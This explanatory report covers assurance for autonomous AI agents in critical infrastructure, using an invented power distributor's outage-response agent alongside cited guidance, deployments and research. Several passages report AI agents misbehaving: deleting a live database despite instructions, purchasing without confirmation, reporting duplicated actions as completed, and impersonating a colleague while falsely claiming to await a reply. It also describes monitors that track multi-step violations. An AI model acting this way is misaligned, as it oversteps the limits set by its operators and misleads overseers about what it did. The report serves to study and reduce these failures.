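# Assurance for Autonomous AI Agents in Critical Infrastructure

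## What agents, critical infrastructure and assurance are

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that plans steps and carries them out through other programs, without a person approving each one. Infrastructure operators, the organisations that run power grids, water works, hospitals, banks and telephone networks, have started to let agents act in their systems, whereas earlier AI tools only gave advice. An operator answers to regulators and customers for what happens on its network, whether a person or a program caused it. If it lets an agent send out repair crews, it needs good grounds for believing that the agent will send the right one, and it must be able to show those grounds to others. Engineers call this assurance, and they practised it on aircraft software and factory controls for decades before AI agents appeared.

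### The parts of an agent

The Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC) wrote *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* in 2026 with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance breaks an agent down into a model, external tools, external data sources, memory and planning workflows, and lists permissions among the agent's attributes.

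The model is usually a large language model (LLM), a program that takes in text and produces text. It cannot act on other systems without tools, which are functions that other software offers, such as "open a work order". To use a tool, the model produces a short, structured request, which the surrounding software then runs. Data sources supply facts that were not in the model's training data, such as tonight's alarms. Memory is a store of notes that the software keeps and gives back to the model later. The planning workflow is the code that calls the model repeatedly, each time with the results so far, until the task ends. Permissions determine which requests the other systems will accept.

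The example from here on is an invented electricity distributor, which runs the local lines and substations that bring power to homes. It has bought an outage-response agent from a vendor. The vendor built the agent on a model from another company, the developer. The agent's standing goal is to restore supply as quickly as is safe. One night during a storm, a circuit breaker at a substation opens and 1,400 homes lose power.

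1. The alarm reaches the agent's data feed and starts it. The surrounding software assembles a prompt from the goal, the distributor's rules, the alarm, a description of each tool and a note from memory: a fallen branch tripped the same line in March, near the river crossing.
2. The model returns a plan and a first tool request, for the latest readings from sensors along the line. The software checks that the agent may read them, fetches them and adds them to the prompt.
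3. The readings place the fault between two switches. The model requests a work order for that stretch, and the work-order system sends back a number.
4. The model asks for the crew roster, picks the nearest qualified crew on shift and dispatches it.
5. A stock check shows two insulators left of the type on those poles, so the agent orders more.
6. The agent drafts a switching request: open one switch to cut off the damaged stretch, then close another to feed the remaining homes from a neighbouring line. The request appears on a screen in the control room, where a person checks it and either carries it out or refuses.
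7. The agent saves a note about the fault and waits for the crew's report.

The model worked out that sequence from a goal and a handful of readings, whereas a conventional outage script would run the same prewritten steps every time. The model's steps may differ on the next such night. In joint guidance on AI in industrial systems, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and ASD's ACSC point out that engineers usually build randomness into an LLM, so the same input does not always produce the same response.

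### The same request to an assistant

An assistant is an AI tool that returns text or advice, which a person then decides whether to act on. If the distributor had bought an assistant instead, a dispatcher would paste in the alarm and ask what to do. The reply could be identical to the agent's plan, since both products can use the same model. But the dispatcher reads it, remembers that the suggested crew has just worked a double shift, calls a different one and opens the work order by hand. A person makes every change to the distributor's systems, under their own login. With the agent, the first person to consider the choice of crew carefully may be the crew leader, after being dispatched.

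Whether a system is an agent or an assistant therefore depends on what happens to its output and has little to do with the quality of the model. An assistant that looks up live sensor readings is still an assistant as long as it changes nothing. A single product can be both. The outage-response agent acts by itself on work orders, crews and parts, but for switching it works as an assistant, proposing each step for a person to take.

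Official definitions vary somewhat. ASD's ACSC and its partners contrast agents with generative AI, which produces text and images for people to use or act on. CISA and ASD's ACSC define agents more broadly, as software that uses AI models to process data, make decisions and initiate autonomous actions. This definition includes agents without a language model. The outage-response agent fits both definitions.

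### Critical infrastructure, IT and OT

Critical infrastructure means the systems and services whose failure would do serious harm well beyond the organisation that runs them. Countries draw up their own lists. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), collects security resources for ten sectors: chemicals, communications, critical manufacturing, dams, energy, food and agriculture, healthcare, nuclear, transport, and water. The list does not include banks, although most people would call payments essential. The guide covers computers that control physical things, and banks depend mainly on computers that handle information.

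Information technology (IT) covers systems such as email, billing and payroll. Operational technology (OT), as NIST defines it, covers programmable systems and devices that interact with the physical environment or manage devices that do. Pump controllers and the equipment that opens a breaker are examples of OT.

Office IT and operational technology (OT) have to be managed differently. An office can usually restart a frozen server and lose a few minutes, but NIST warns that rebooting is often unacceptable in OT, where owners must plan outages days or weeks ahead. Office equipment lasts three to five years and OT typically ten to fifteen, with some systems passing twenty, so an agent bought this year may have to work with controllers that are more than twenty years old. Information security programmes typically put confidentiality first, then integrity, then availability, whereas OT puts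 safety first and confidentiality last. Locking an account after three wrong passwords is sensible in an accounts department but could be dangerous at a control-room console during an emergency. NIST considers any security measure that impairs safety unacceptable.

"Safety" here means only functional safety, which is the protection of people and property from physical harm when a control system fails. CISA and ASD's ACSC use the word the same way. Much writing on AI uses it more broadly, to cover risks from offensive language to human extinction, so an AI vendor and a grid engineer can agree that a product is "safe" and mean different things.

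Engineers commonly sort industrial systems using the Purdue model, which ranks them by distance from the physical process. The groupings below follow the joint guidance and include an example from the distributor at each level.

| Purdue level | What belongs there | Example at the distributor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Field devices | A current sensor on a power line |
| 1 | Local controllers | A remote terminal unit, the box in a substation that collects readings and passes commands to the breaker |
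| 2 | Local supervision | The screen on which control-room staff see and operate breakers |
| 3 | Site-wide supervision | A historian, the database that stores readings over time |
| 4 and 5 | Business networks | The work-order server |

According to CISA and ASD's ACSC, predictive models, the older kind of machine learning that might flag an overheating transformer, typically run at levels 0 to 3. LLMs typically run at levels 4 and 5, potentially on data exported from the lower levels. The outage-response agent fits this pattern because it runs on the business network and receives a copy of the alarms and readings that the OT side pushes out. The agencies prefer this arrangement because it leaves no standing connection into the OT network.

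A network diagram would therefore show no line from the agent to the breaker. The agent can still affect the breaker through people, when someone in the control room agrees to its request and operates the switch. It can also reach level 0 through crews, who work on the equipment in the field.

### What the outage-response agent may do

The distributor has given the agent these tools and permissions.

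| Tool | The agent may do alone | A person must approve or do | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm and sensor feed | Read the exported copy | – | Sending anything to OT equipment |
| Work-order system | Open and update orders | Close an order (crew supervisor) | Deleting orders |
| Crew roster and dispatch | Send a crew that is on shift | Call in an off-duty crew (duty manager) | Editing crew qualifications |
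| Parts store and purchasing | Reserve stock; place orders up to $5,000 with approved suppliers | Place larger orders (duty manager) | Adding a supplier |
| Switching requests | Draft and submit a request | Approve and carry out every switching step (control-room staff) | Operating a switch |
| Memory | Read and write its own notes | – | Changing the distributor's rules |
| Parts sub-agent | Start one helper agent that compares stock and prices, with read-only access | – | Giving the helper any further access |

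The agent logs in under its own identity, never a dispatcher's. Software outside the model enforces the table and writes the audit trail, the record from which investigators can reconstruct the agent's inputs, decisions and actions. The agent cannot edit its permissions or the audit trail.

Much of this follows the advice of ASD's ACSC and its partners. They recommend least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access its task needs. They also say that agents should not be able to modify their own privileges, and that system designers or operators, never the agent, should decide which steps require human approval. The distributor goes beyond their advice to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, since sending people to a damaged power line in a storm is hard to describe as low-risk.

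The table also leaves many of the agent's choices unrestricted. For example, the agent may send any crew on shift, including the wrong one. Narrower written limits on tasks, conditions and thresholds, which together make up an operating envelope, must restrict these choices.

### Assurance

Assurance is justified confidence, backed by evidence others can inspect, that a system will do what its users require of it. The NIST glossary gives a close equivalent, "grounds for justified confidence that a claim has been or will be achieved", and adds that assurance normally attaches to specific claims. "The agent sends only crews qualified for the voltage of the line" is therefore a better starting point than "the agent is reliable", because someone could begin to check it.

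ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2025), the international standard for assurance vocabulary, describes claims that rest on argument and evidence. For the claim about crews, the evidence might be the results of 2,000 simulated outages, plus the settings of a filter that hides unqualified crews from the agent. Whoever makes the claim must then argue that this evidence is enough, for example by showing that the simulated storms resemble real ones and that nothing the model produces can switch off the filter. The full written argument is called an assurance case. Assurance work can also show that the claim is false or that the evidence is too weak to tell.

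ISO/IEC/IEEE says the standard's vocabulary does not cover assurance of a service that someone operates and manages on an ongoing basis. This gap matters for agents because an agent that runs every night, on a model its developer may update, looks a lot like such a service.

The word "assurance" came from accountancy, according to the UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024). Engineers took up the practice in earnest when small computers began to do work that could hurt people. In November 1981, the Radio Technical Commission for Aeronautics, a US industry body, issued DO-178, which set out how makers of airborne equipment built on microcomputers should verify, validate, document and maintain their software. Manufacturers had to provide evidence before the FAA, the US aviation regulator, would approve their software, and an FAA circular then told them they could use DO-178 as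 "a means, but not the only means" of getting that approval.

Industrial plants were going through something similar. *Safety critical systems* (Bell, 2017) traces about 35 years of guidelines and standards, beginning with early worries about programmable electronics. The ILO Encyclopaedia (2011), from the International Labour Organization, lists problems beyond the code, including poor workmanship in installation, weak operating and maintenance procedures, doubts about whether staff were competent, and documents that nobody had properly checked against what was actually in the plant. Britain's Health and Safety Executive responded with guidelines, and Germany with a draft standard in 1990. The problem of unchecked documents applies to agents too, because a permissions table is useful only if it matches the permissions the agent really has.

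People often use "assurance" loosely to mean related activities, especially testing. *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI*, a framework for public-sector teams, distinguishes testing, which generates evidence, from evaluation, which interprets that evidence in context, and assurance, which gives confidence. The 2,000 simulated outages are testing. If they all took place in daylight with a full roster, a good test score would give the distributor little assurance about how the agent would perform on a stormy night.

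Security is also narrower than assurance. It protects information and systems from unauthorised access, alteration and disruption, but an agent that no attacker has touched can still send a crew to the wrong village. Assurance does depend on security, because nobody can vouch for an agent that outsiders can steer. NIST's *System Assurance* entry requires a system both to function as intended and to be free of exploitable vulnerabilities.

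Compliance means meeting the rules that apply. The UK government treats compliance audits as one assurance technique among several, which seems right, because an audit is only as useful as the rules it checks. CISA and ASD's ACSC observe that current international AI standards broadly assume an IT setting. The distributor could therefore meet them all and still show little about what its agent does to a power line.

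Trust is the easiest of these to mistake for assurance. NIST's *Engineering Trustworthy Secure Systems* (2022) defines trust as a belief that something meets expectations, which people can hold whether or not the thing deserves it. Trustworthiness requires evidence. Control-room staff who have watched the agent handle forty storms well will trust it, and those storms are evidence. But if none of them took out two substations at once, the staff have learned very little about how the agent would handle that. According to Dstl's *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems*, a plain-language guide from the UK's defence laboratory, even a system that has earned trust should keep some supervision, and assurance lets people have the system do a lot more at a lot less risk.

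## How far infrastructure operators have deployed agents

As of late 2026, electricity companies have publicly described using AI mostly to forecast demand, inspect equipment or plan new connections, with people deciding what to do with the results. A few operators have gone further. One state-owned utility plans to have agents carry out whole processes on their own, and an industrial security specialist has reported early uses of agents at battery, solar and wind farms and in mining. There is less evidence about uses that come closer to controlling physical equipment.

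### Named deployments

Utility Dive (2026), a trade publication on the US electricity industry, has collected its reports on AI at named utilities from July 2025 to September 2026. They cover only the power sector, so they are a poor guide to hospitals or banks. The table sorts the main cases by how much the AI does without a person. The reports do not give Purdue levels, so the levels here are estimates based on what each tool does. The last row comes from Robert Lee, head of the industrial security company Dragos, in the company's *Preparing Critical Infrastructure for the AI Revolution* (2026). He did not name any operators.

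| Operator | Use | Likely Purdue level | Autonomy | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Con Edison (New York) | Inspections, mapping, spotting likely equipment faults | 4–5 | Advises | In use, September 2026 |
| New York Power Authority | Checking drone data for vegetation management | 4–5 | Advises | In use, September 2026 |
| Portland General Electric (Oregon) | Finding spare grid capacity for data centres | 4–5 | Advises | In use, October 2025 |
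| National Grid (New York) | Finding spare grid capacity for large customers | 4–5 | Advises | Announced March 2026, in use by September |
| Exelon (five states and Washington, DC) | Planning routes and grid connections | 4–5 | Advises | Roll-out announced September 2026 |
| Santee Cooper (South Carolina) | Load and financial forecasts | 4–5 | Advises | Being introduced, September 2026 |
| Silicon Valley Power (California) | Cutting a data centre's power use | Outside the utility's own systems | Acts on the utility's request, within agreed limits | Pilot in preparation, June 2026 |
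| Santee Cooper | Multi-step processes, not specified | Unknown | Acts alone | Planned, September 2026 |
| Unnamed operators | Decisions at battery, solar and wind farms and in mining | Probably 1–3 | Acts alone | "Some early deployments", early 2026 |

Santee Cooper, which supplies power and water, is the clearest case of a named operator choosing to use AI agents. At a press conference on 2 September 2026, its finance chief, Tami Wilson, said that generative AI would write first drafts, while agentic AI would "execute multi-step processes autonomously". The utility declined to name the processes, but Wilson said that people would remain responsible for accountability and risk management. The uses that Santee Cooper has described are in finance and forecasting, so its first agents may do office work, but this is a guess.

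Con Edison also uses AI in customer service. This could mean an assistant that drafts replies or an agent that changes customers' accounts.

Although the planning tools are labelled "advises", their findings can affect how soon a utility connects new customers. Portland General Electric and National Grid both use software from GridCARE, a California start-up. A grid that looks full is often full for only a few days a year, when demand peaks. GridCARE's software analyses a very large number of operating scenarios to find those periods, then looks for flexible resources, such as batteries and on-site generators, that could cover them. If it finds enough, the utility can connect a new customer without waiting for a new line. Portland General Electric said in October 2025 that this had freed more than 80 megawatts for data centres. National Grid and GridCARE hope to cut some connection times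 from several years to between six and twelve months.

Silicon Valley Power's pilot uses software from another company, Emerald AI, that does change something physical. When the utility sends a request to reduce load, the software slows or pauses computing jobs at the data centre, or moves them to another site. The two sides agree the limits beforehand, with the utility setting the size, notice and length of a reduction and the data centre setting a floor that protects its critical work. In a simulated weather emergency in Oregon, the software cut a data centre's power use by 20%. Emerald AI calls its product an orchestration layer, and it may be closer to conventional optimisation than to an agent. Even so, Silicon Valley Power's chief operating officer said it was "non-negotiable" that the utility have full control of the breaker that feeds the data centre, in case the software fails to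 reduce the load.

The fictional distributor's outage-response agent, which sends out crews by itself, therefore has more autonomy than any agent a named utility in the table has described in detail.

### AI in the control loop

Lee writes that early adopters are now putting AI into a different part of the business, the control loop. In a control loop, a controller reads a sensor, decides what to do, adjusts the equipment and reads the sensor again. At a battery farm, for example, the loop might check the grid's frequency and the charge left in the batteries, then order them to charge or discharge. Before this, according to Lee, industrial companies had for years used machine learning for support work such as modelling and weather forecasting, while people kept direct control of critical decisions.

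It is hard to tell how many operators have deployed agents. Early in 2026, Lee wrote of serious conversations and "some early deployments" of agents making decisions at battery, solar and wind farms and in mining. In September, Lee wrote only that some early adopters were "exploring" agents in the same industries (*Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first*, 2026). "Exploring" could mean a working trial or a few meetings. The change may be only a difference in wording, but it is a reason not to rely heavily on the earlier account.

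Lee is unusually well placed to know, since Dragos works inside its customers' industrial networks. But the company also sells monitoring for those networks, so it benefits if operators worry about what AI is doing there. His account is good evidence that such uses have begun, but weak evidence that they are common, because he doesn't name the operators or say how many there are.

Sean Burri, an infrastructure engineer at Dominion Energy, similarly wrote in a May 2026 opinion piece for Utility Dive that grids that isolate faults and reroute power by themselves are "no longer speculative". Burri added that developers are working on agents to run microgrids, which are small local networks that can operate apart from the main grid. Automatic rerouting does not need an AI model, however, so a grid that does this is not necessarily run by agents.

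Lee worries about two kinds of failure. In the first, an AI vendor goes bankrupt or is sold, and its product suddenly becomes unavailable after the operator has forgotten how to run the plant without it. In the second, something breaks and nobody can work out why, because the AI has made the system more complicated and the operator never monitored its OT network properly. Many operators already have the second problem without AI.

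### The US energy department's grid tools

The US Department of Energy is funding a large amount of grid AI through the Genesis Mission, a programme that connects national laboratories' supercomputers, data and AI models for research. In July, the department's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026) listed 278 projects across many fields of science. By October the total was 297, according to the department's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). US government documents have used "Super Intelligence (SI)" as a label for AI since autumn 2026, and it implies no particular level of ability.

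These numbers describe research projects rather than deployments. Universities lead 168 of the first 278 projects, and companies lead 19. The teams will develop and demonstrate research workflows, and their selection only begins negotiations over funding. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *Genesis Mission Awards to Accelerate AI Integration Across PNNL Science Mission* (2026) describes the first phase as a search for promising approaches. One of the laboratory's projects will use AI to improve decisions about planning and running power systems.

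A bigger grid project is developing GridFM, a foundation model (a general model that others can adapt to many tasks). Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Brookhaven Lab to Lead $14M AI Project for Nation's Electric Grid* describes three years of research costing $14.2 million. The goal is to simulate, within 24 hours, a billion scenarios for adding new loads to the grid. Standard models can take months or more to make such projections, according to *Brookhaven Lab leads artificial intelligence project for energy grid innovation* (Harrington, 2026). Con Edison, National Grid, Alabama Power and several other utilities and grid organisations are taking part.

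Catherine Jereza, an assistant energy secretary, told Harrington that GridFM could also help utilities respond to cyberattacks and decide on load shedding, which means cutting off some customers to keep the rest supplied. She said AI can reduce the need for load shedding by more than 50%. GridFM's funding had only just been announced, so that figure cannot come from the project.

The other grid tools also mostly give people information. *ASU awarded DOE Genesis Mission grant for electrical grid reliability research* (ASU News, 2026) describes a planning tool that speeds up the study of different scenarios. *Genesis Mission's AI-Driven Research To Strengthen US Grid, Supply Chains* (Medeiros Coad, 2026) reports on faster contingency analysis, which tests whether the grid would stay stable if a generator or line failed. The same team draws on eGridGPT, a language model for grid operators. *AI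 Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026) describes real-time support for operators.

Nuclear power may be the exception. In *Microsoft’s $60 Million Genesis Mission Commitment Puts Nuclear AI at the Center* (2026), Larson describes a partnership that is using AI to automate reactor control at national laboratories and to reduce licensing paperwork. Laboratory reactors differ greatly from commercial power stations, but automated control would put AI in the loop that Lee describes.

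### Adoption surveys

Surveys give larger deployment numbers than the named cases, but less detail about what the AI does. The three surveys below all come from companies that sell technology.

The most useful survey is from Netwrix, an identity security firm, which questioned 2,317 security professionals at 1,889 organisations in 60 industries worldwide. Utility Dive reported in June 2026 that 41% of the organisations said they let AI agents access sensitive data and perform vital tasks. About three quarters said they were not fully overseeing what AI accounts did in their systems. The sample mixes infrastructure operators with other businesses, and the 41% figure does not distinguish pilots from production use. The figure probably reflects office IT much more than operational technology.

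Netwrix also found that 43% of the companies that used AI widely had suffered a data breach in the past year, compared with 11% of those that did not. This does not show that AI caused the breaches. Heavy users may be larger companies, with more to steal and more staff looking for intruders. The heavy users also took managing accounts and permissions most seriously.

IBM's *Utilities in the AI era* reports that 94% of surveyed utility executives expected AI to contribute significantly to revenue growth within three years. This is weak evidence of deployment, because an executive could expect that growth before their company had bought any AI systems.

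Itron, which makes smart meters, reported in 2025 that 41% of North American utilities had "fully integrated" AI, data analytics and grid edge intelligence (computing in or near customers' meters), according to the technology vendor Introl. The match with Netwrix's 41% is a coincidence. Because the wording combines three things, a utility with good meter analytics but no agents might reasonably count itself in.

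Regulators could get better data by requiring companies to report their AI use. In September 2026, New York's utility regulator ordered companies to file a full inventory of their AI uses, after finding that the actual extent "remains unclear". A complete inventory would show more about real use than all three surveys, even though it would cover only one state.

### Why operators are adopting AI

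US electricity consumption has grown by about 1.7% a year since 2020, compared with 0.1% a year in the decade before, according to the venture investor Tyler Lancaster in POWER Magazine's *AI for Utilities*. Utilities have announced about $1.4 trillion of capital spending over the next five years, almost double the earlier pace. Lancaster has a stake in the case for AI because his firm invests in this kind of technology, but growing demand would put pressure on utilities regardless.

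Load growth mainly creates demand for forecasting and planning tools, and most of the named cases involve them. Forecasting errors are also expensive. At Santee Cooper, a one-degree error in the temperature forecast can change the power needed by about 100 megawatts. If that leaves the utility short on a very hot or cold day, emergency power can cost up to $100,000 an hour.

Labour shortages give operators a stronger reason to deploy agents. The workforce that maintains the grid is ageing, much of the equipment is between 30 and 80 years old, and Lancaster reports that weather-related outages have risen by more than 60% in a decade. An assistant can help an overworked dispatcher decide faster, but an agent can do some of the dispatcher's work, so an operator that cannot hire enough people for storm nights has an obvious reason to want an agent.

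Boards and investors also press operators to deploy agents, for reasons that have little to do with any particular task. Lee writes that companies would adopt these products more slowly if they were not called "AI". He says the hurry shortens testing and leads operators to trust new vendors too much.

Several things slow adoption. Utilities put new suppliers through long security and operational reviews, and often isolate AI systems that connect to critical equipment. Burri adds that many control systems are decades old and cannot handle the fast data streams that modern analytics need, and that staff used to manual control may distrust a machine's recommendations. For these reasons, POWER Magazine expects utilities to keep adopting AI in phases, testing each use before extending it.

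### Is adoption outrunning safeguards?

In *Load-Bearing*, a Carnegie Endowment paper published on 3 December 2026, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky argue that operators are adopting AI faster than anyone can make it safe to depend on. Their main concern is that this will be hard to reverse. As operators begin to rely on AI for core work, it gradually replaces staff, so fewer people can step in when it fails. Meanwhile, the models change and become more deeply embedded in the systems around them. Safeguards that an operator could add fairly cheaply today then become very expensive or impractical.

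The authors compare the adoption of agents to that of the internet. Utilities began connecting their systems to the internet in the 1990s and have struggled with the resulting cyber threats ever since. The authors think the stakes are higher with agents, because a failed control system could leave homes without power or water.

They also point out that AI and infrastructure depend on each other. AI needs electricity, water and telecommunications, and the companies that supply these increasingly use AI. If the distributor's agent runs in a data centre on the part of the grid that the storm damages, the agent could lose power just when the distributor needs it.

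The public evidence does not support the strongest part of this argument, that AI is already becoming essential to managing the grid. If Con Edison's inspection tool stopped working, inspections would slow down but the power would stay on. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) found in October that utilities were using AI to forecast demand and decide which maintenance to do first. Uneven results and outputs that nobody could audit were hindering wider use, and one expert said most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had done and why. In those cases, the lack of safeguards is holding adoption back. Silicon Valley Power also wants a safeguard first, in its case control of the breaker.

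But decisions based on software's advice can also be hard to reverse. Once Portland General Electric has connected a data centre because software found capacity for it, the utility has to supply it even if the analysis later turns out to be wrong. A utility that retires its old forecasting models and loses the people who understood them would also find it hard to go back. Pendleton and colleagues' claim that dependence is hard to reverse is therefore better supported than their claim about how far it has already gone. If most use is still advisory, there may still be time to act on their warning.

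The claim that safeguards are not keeping up looks strongest for office agents, where Netwrix found widespread gaps in oversight. Too few cases of agents in control loops have been documented to say whether the same is true there.

Delaying AI adoption also carries risks. In a white paper called "The Deferral Trap", reported by SC Media, Dr Mussington argues that an institution that delays falls further behind its attackers every month because its staff gain no experience of defending with AI. The OT Cyber Coalition, an industry group, reports in *The Missing Pillar of AI Security* that attackers are already using AI against industrial controllers.

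The two positions are closer than they appear. Mussington wants governed adoption, and Pendleton and colleagues want operators to add safeguards while investment is strong enough to pay for them. They would probably disagree about an operator that cannot yet govern an agent properly. For the distributor, waiting a year might mean slower repairs for one more storm season, while removing the agent in five years, after the experienced dispatchers have retired, could mean years of hiring and training.

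## Why agents need more assurance than assistants

An agent needs more assurance than an assistant doing the same job, because its mistakes can take effect before anyone has looked at them. The argument has four premises:

1. An assistant's error reaches the world through a person, who can stop it.
2. An agent's action takes effect directly.
3. A sequence of steps can do harm even when each step is acceptable.
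4. Some actions are irreversible.

If these hold, the distributor needs good answers from the agent and also evidence about its actions, permissions and running conditions, such as how current its data is and which model version it uses.

### A person who can stop the error

If an assistant suggests a crew that has just worked a double shift, a dispatcher who knows this can correct the mistake in seconds, but an agent would have sent the crew before the dispatcher could step in.

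Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that reliability requirements should rise with autonomy. They write that software which succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when it acts alone.

If the distributor had, hypothetically, 200 outages a year, a tool that was right 90% of the time would produce 20 bad plans. A dispatcher who caught nine in ten of them would let two through. Without the dispatcher, the agent would have to be right 99% of the time to do as well.

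Rabanser and colleagues also cite two cases in which software acted despite a safeguard. Replit's coding tool deleted a live database although it had been told not to, and OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses websites, made a purchase without the user's confirmation. Telling a model to ask first is a poor substitute for blocking the action until a person approves it.

### Acceptable steps that add up to harm

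The agent might send the nearest qualified crew to each of six faults in one night and leave no crew within an hour of the hospital. Checking each dispatch separately would not reveal the problem, because each choice is sensible on its own.

The same thing can happen with information. *SafetyDrift* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) describes an agent that reads a confidential file, writes a summary and emails it outside the company. The distributor's agent might read in an old work order that a customer uses a ventilator at home, copy this into the new order to explain the urgency, then paste the order into a message to a parts supplier.

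Dhodapkar and Pishori collected 357 runs of an agent on 40 simulated tasks and compared ways of catching violations in sequences of steps. On 72 test runs, a language model that judged each step in isolation caught 53% of violations and raised false alarms on 38% of the safe runs. A monitor that kept track of what the agent had already read and done caught 95%, with false alarms on 12%.

The comparison favors the monitor because the monitor used much the same rules that defined a violation. Those rules also ignored what an email contained, so the language model may have been right to approve some emails that counted as leaks. The six dispatches are still enough to show that someone has to examine whole runs as well as single steps, so the premise doesn't depend on the comparison's numbers.

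### Actions that are hard to undo

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for undoing an action exactly. A full record of the earlier state must exist, the agent must be able to restore that state without anyone else's help, and no outsider may have seen or acted on the change. Cancelling a work order might meet all three if no crew has seen it. Cancelling a parts order fails the second, because the supplier has to agree. Recalling a crew that has spent two hours driving the wrong way fails the third, because the crew has already acted on the order and cannot recover that time.

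Researchers at a small lab in Singapore classified 536 tools that agents can use. In draft labels, they marked 115 of the 203 tools that do more than read, or 57%, as irreversible. When one of the researchers reviewed a sample with AI help, only about half of the ratings matched the draft labels. In nearly all of the mismatches, the reviewer rated the action as harder to undo, so the 57% may be too low.

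Undoing an agent's mistake can also cause damage. If the distributor restored its work-order database to the moment before the mistake, it would erase everything dispatchers had entered since.

Agents cause a related problem when they try to recover from a fault by themselves. Suppose the parts system accepts an order for insulators, but the connection drops before it can confirm. The agent cannot tell whether the order went through. If it orders again, the distributor may pay twice. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026) reports tests of recent models on such faults. With GPT-6 Sol, an OpenAI model, about 20% of the runs with a fault ended in a duplicate action. In 90% of 1,279 runs with duplicates, the agent reported the task as completed, so a person reading its report would have had no reason to check. The agents were no more careful with irreversible actions, such as sending an email.

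*Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) studied agents whose code had failed partway through a series of changes in simulated apps. In 30 of 143 such cases, the agent's recovery did lasting harm. Two thirds of these cases involved duplicates. In the others, the agent deleted a user's data or made a wrong change, such as ordering the wrong product.

Sending a second crew to the same fault is more serious than ordering a second box of insulators, because another village then waits longer for power. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend that operators classify an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, and put reversibility ahead of efficiency when they plan a deployment.

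### What 99% reliability means over 50 steps

The outage-response agent took seven steps to deal with one fault. A storm with seven such faults would take about 50. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, and the steps are independent, the chance that all *n* succeed is *p* multiplied by itself *n* times:

P(all steps correct) = *p*ⁿ

With 99% reliability per step, the agent would complete all 50 steps without an error in about 60% of storms (0.99⁵⁰). With 99.9% per step, this rises to about 95%. To get through 99% of storms without an error, the agent would need about 99.98% reliability per step, or one error in 5,000 steps.

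An assistant can cause a dispatcher less trouble than an agent with the same error rate. The dispatcher reads each of the assistant's answers before asking for the next, so they can catch a mistake in step 3 before it affects step 4.

But the formula is a poor guide to how real agents perform. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on agents that carry out long tasks, calls it a useful starting assumption that nobody has confirmed as a law. The formula makes the simplifying assumptions that errors are independent and never repaired.

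#### Errors are correlated

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested whether models get easy questions right every time. They wrote 136 groups of four closely related questions, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. On single tries, the five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time. The researchers estimated that if the same models were asked each question in a group four times, they would get all sixteen answers right 86% of the time on average.

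That is a large drop, but smaller than the formula predicts. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the best of the five, scored 97.8% on single tries. If its errors were independent, it would get sixteen in a row right about 70% of the time. It did so 92.4% of the time, because its errors fell mostly on a few questions it got wrong almost every time. Across all 18 models in the study, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model never got right and half from questions it got right only sometimes.

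The distributor would need to treat consistent errors differently from occasional ones. If the model misreads one type of alarm every time, a test that includes that alarm will reveal the problem, but running the agent again won't correct it. If the model misreads an alarm one time in fifty, a single test will probably miss the error.

Small differences between models also grow when the models are tested for consistency. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries, but 29.4 points behind on consistency across sixteen tries. A vendor that quotes only single-try accuracy could make two products look similar even when one is much less consistent.

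These figures are better evidence of how errors cluster than of how many to expect, and they are not error rates for dispatching crews. Kelly and colleagues chose questions that at least one model had already answered incorrectly, and they gave the models no tools. About 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading images, whereas the outage-response agent works mainly with text and numbers.

Within a single run, one error can lead to the next, and this correlation can make results worse than the formula predicts. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) cites a coding agent built on GPT-4, a much older model. Its edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. Some of that gap may exist because hard tasks produce more failures. *The Horizon Gap* concludes that long runs tend to end either well or very badly, and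 that researchers cannot yet reliably predict which.

#### Agents can repair mistakes

An agent that misreads a sensor at step 2 may detect at step 3 that the reading makes no sense and fetch it again, but the formula would still count that run as a failure.

Wang and colleagues use a simple model with made-up numbers to show how much repair could matter. At each step, a run without an error has a 3% chance of picking one up. After that, the error has a 5% chance at each step of turning into a failure beyond repair. An agent that never fixes errors has about a 10% chance of avoiding such a failure for 100 steps. If the agent has a 25% chance of fixing the error at each step, that rises to about 60%, even though it makes new errors just as often.

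Real agents often miss chances to correct their errors. In the same paper, the researchers examined 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 68 of them, the record contained evidence of the error before the run failed, but the agents acted on it in only seven. In a failed run from another study, an agent in a simulated company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was stored. It renamed its chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply.

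This evidence makes agents look worse than they are. The researchers studied only failures, so their sample excluded runs that agents had successfully repaired. The runs also come from collections published in 2025, and an AI model classified them without a human check on its consistency.

In other work that Wang and colleagues cite, researchers planted faults in tools and found that agents flagged an explicit error message in 91% of trials but a plausible wrong value in only 59%. The outage-response agent would probably notice if the sensor feed went down, but it might well miss a stuck sensor that kept reporting a normal current.

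The distributor should therefore not put 60% or 95% in its assurance case. It would learn more by running whole simulated storms, deliberately adding mistakes to some of them, and counting how many of those mistakes the agent finds and fixes.

### How errors spread between agents

The joint guidance from ASD's ACSC and its partners describes a scenario in which a small fault grows into a general failure. One agent plans the work, another retrieves information and a third carries out actions. They delegate tasks to one another and choose their own tools, with little checking in between.

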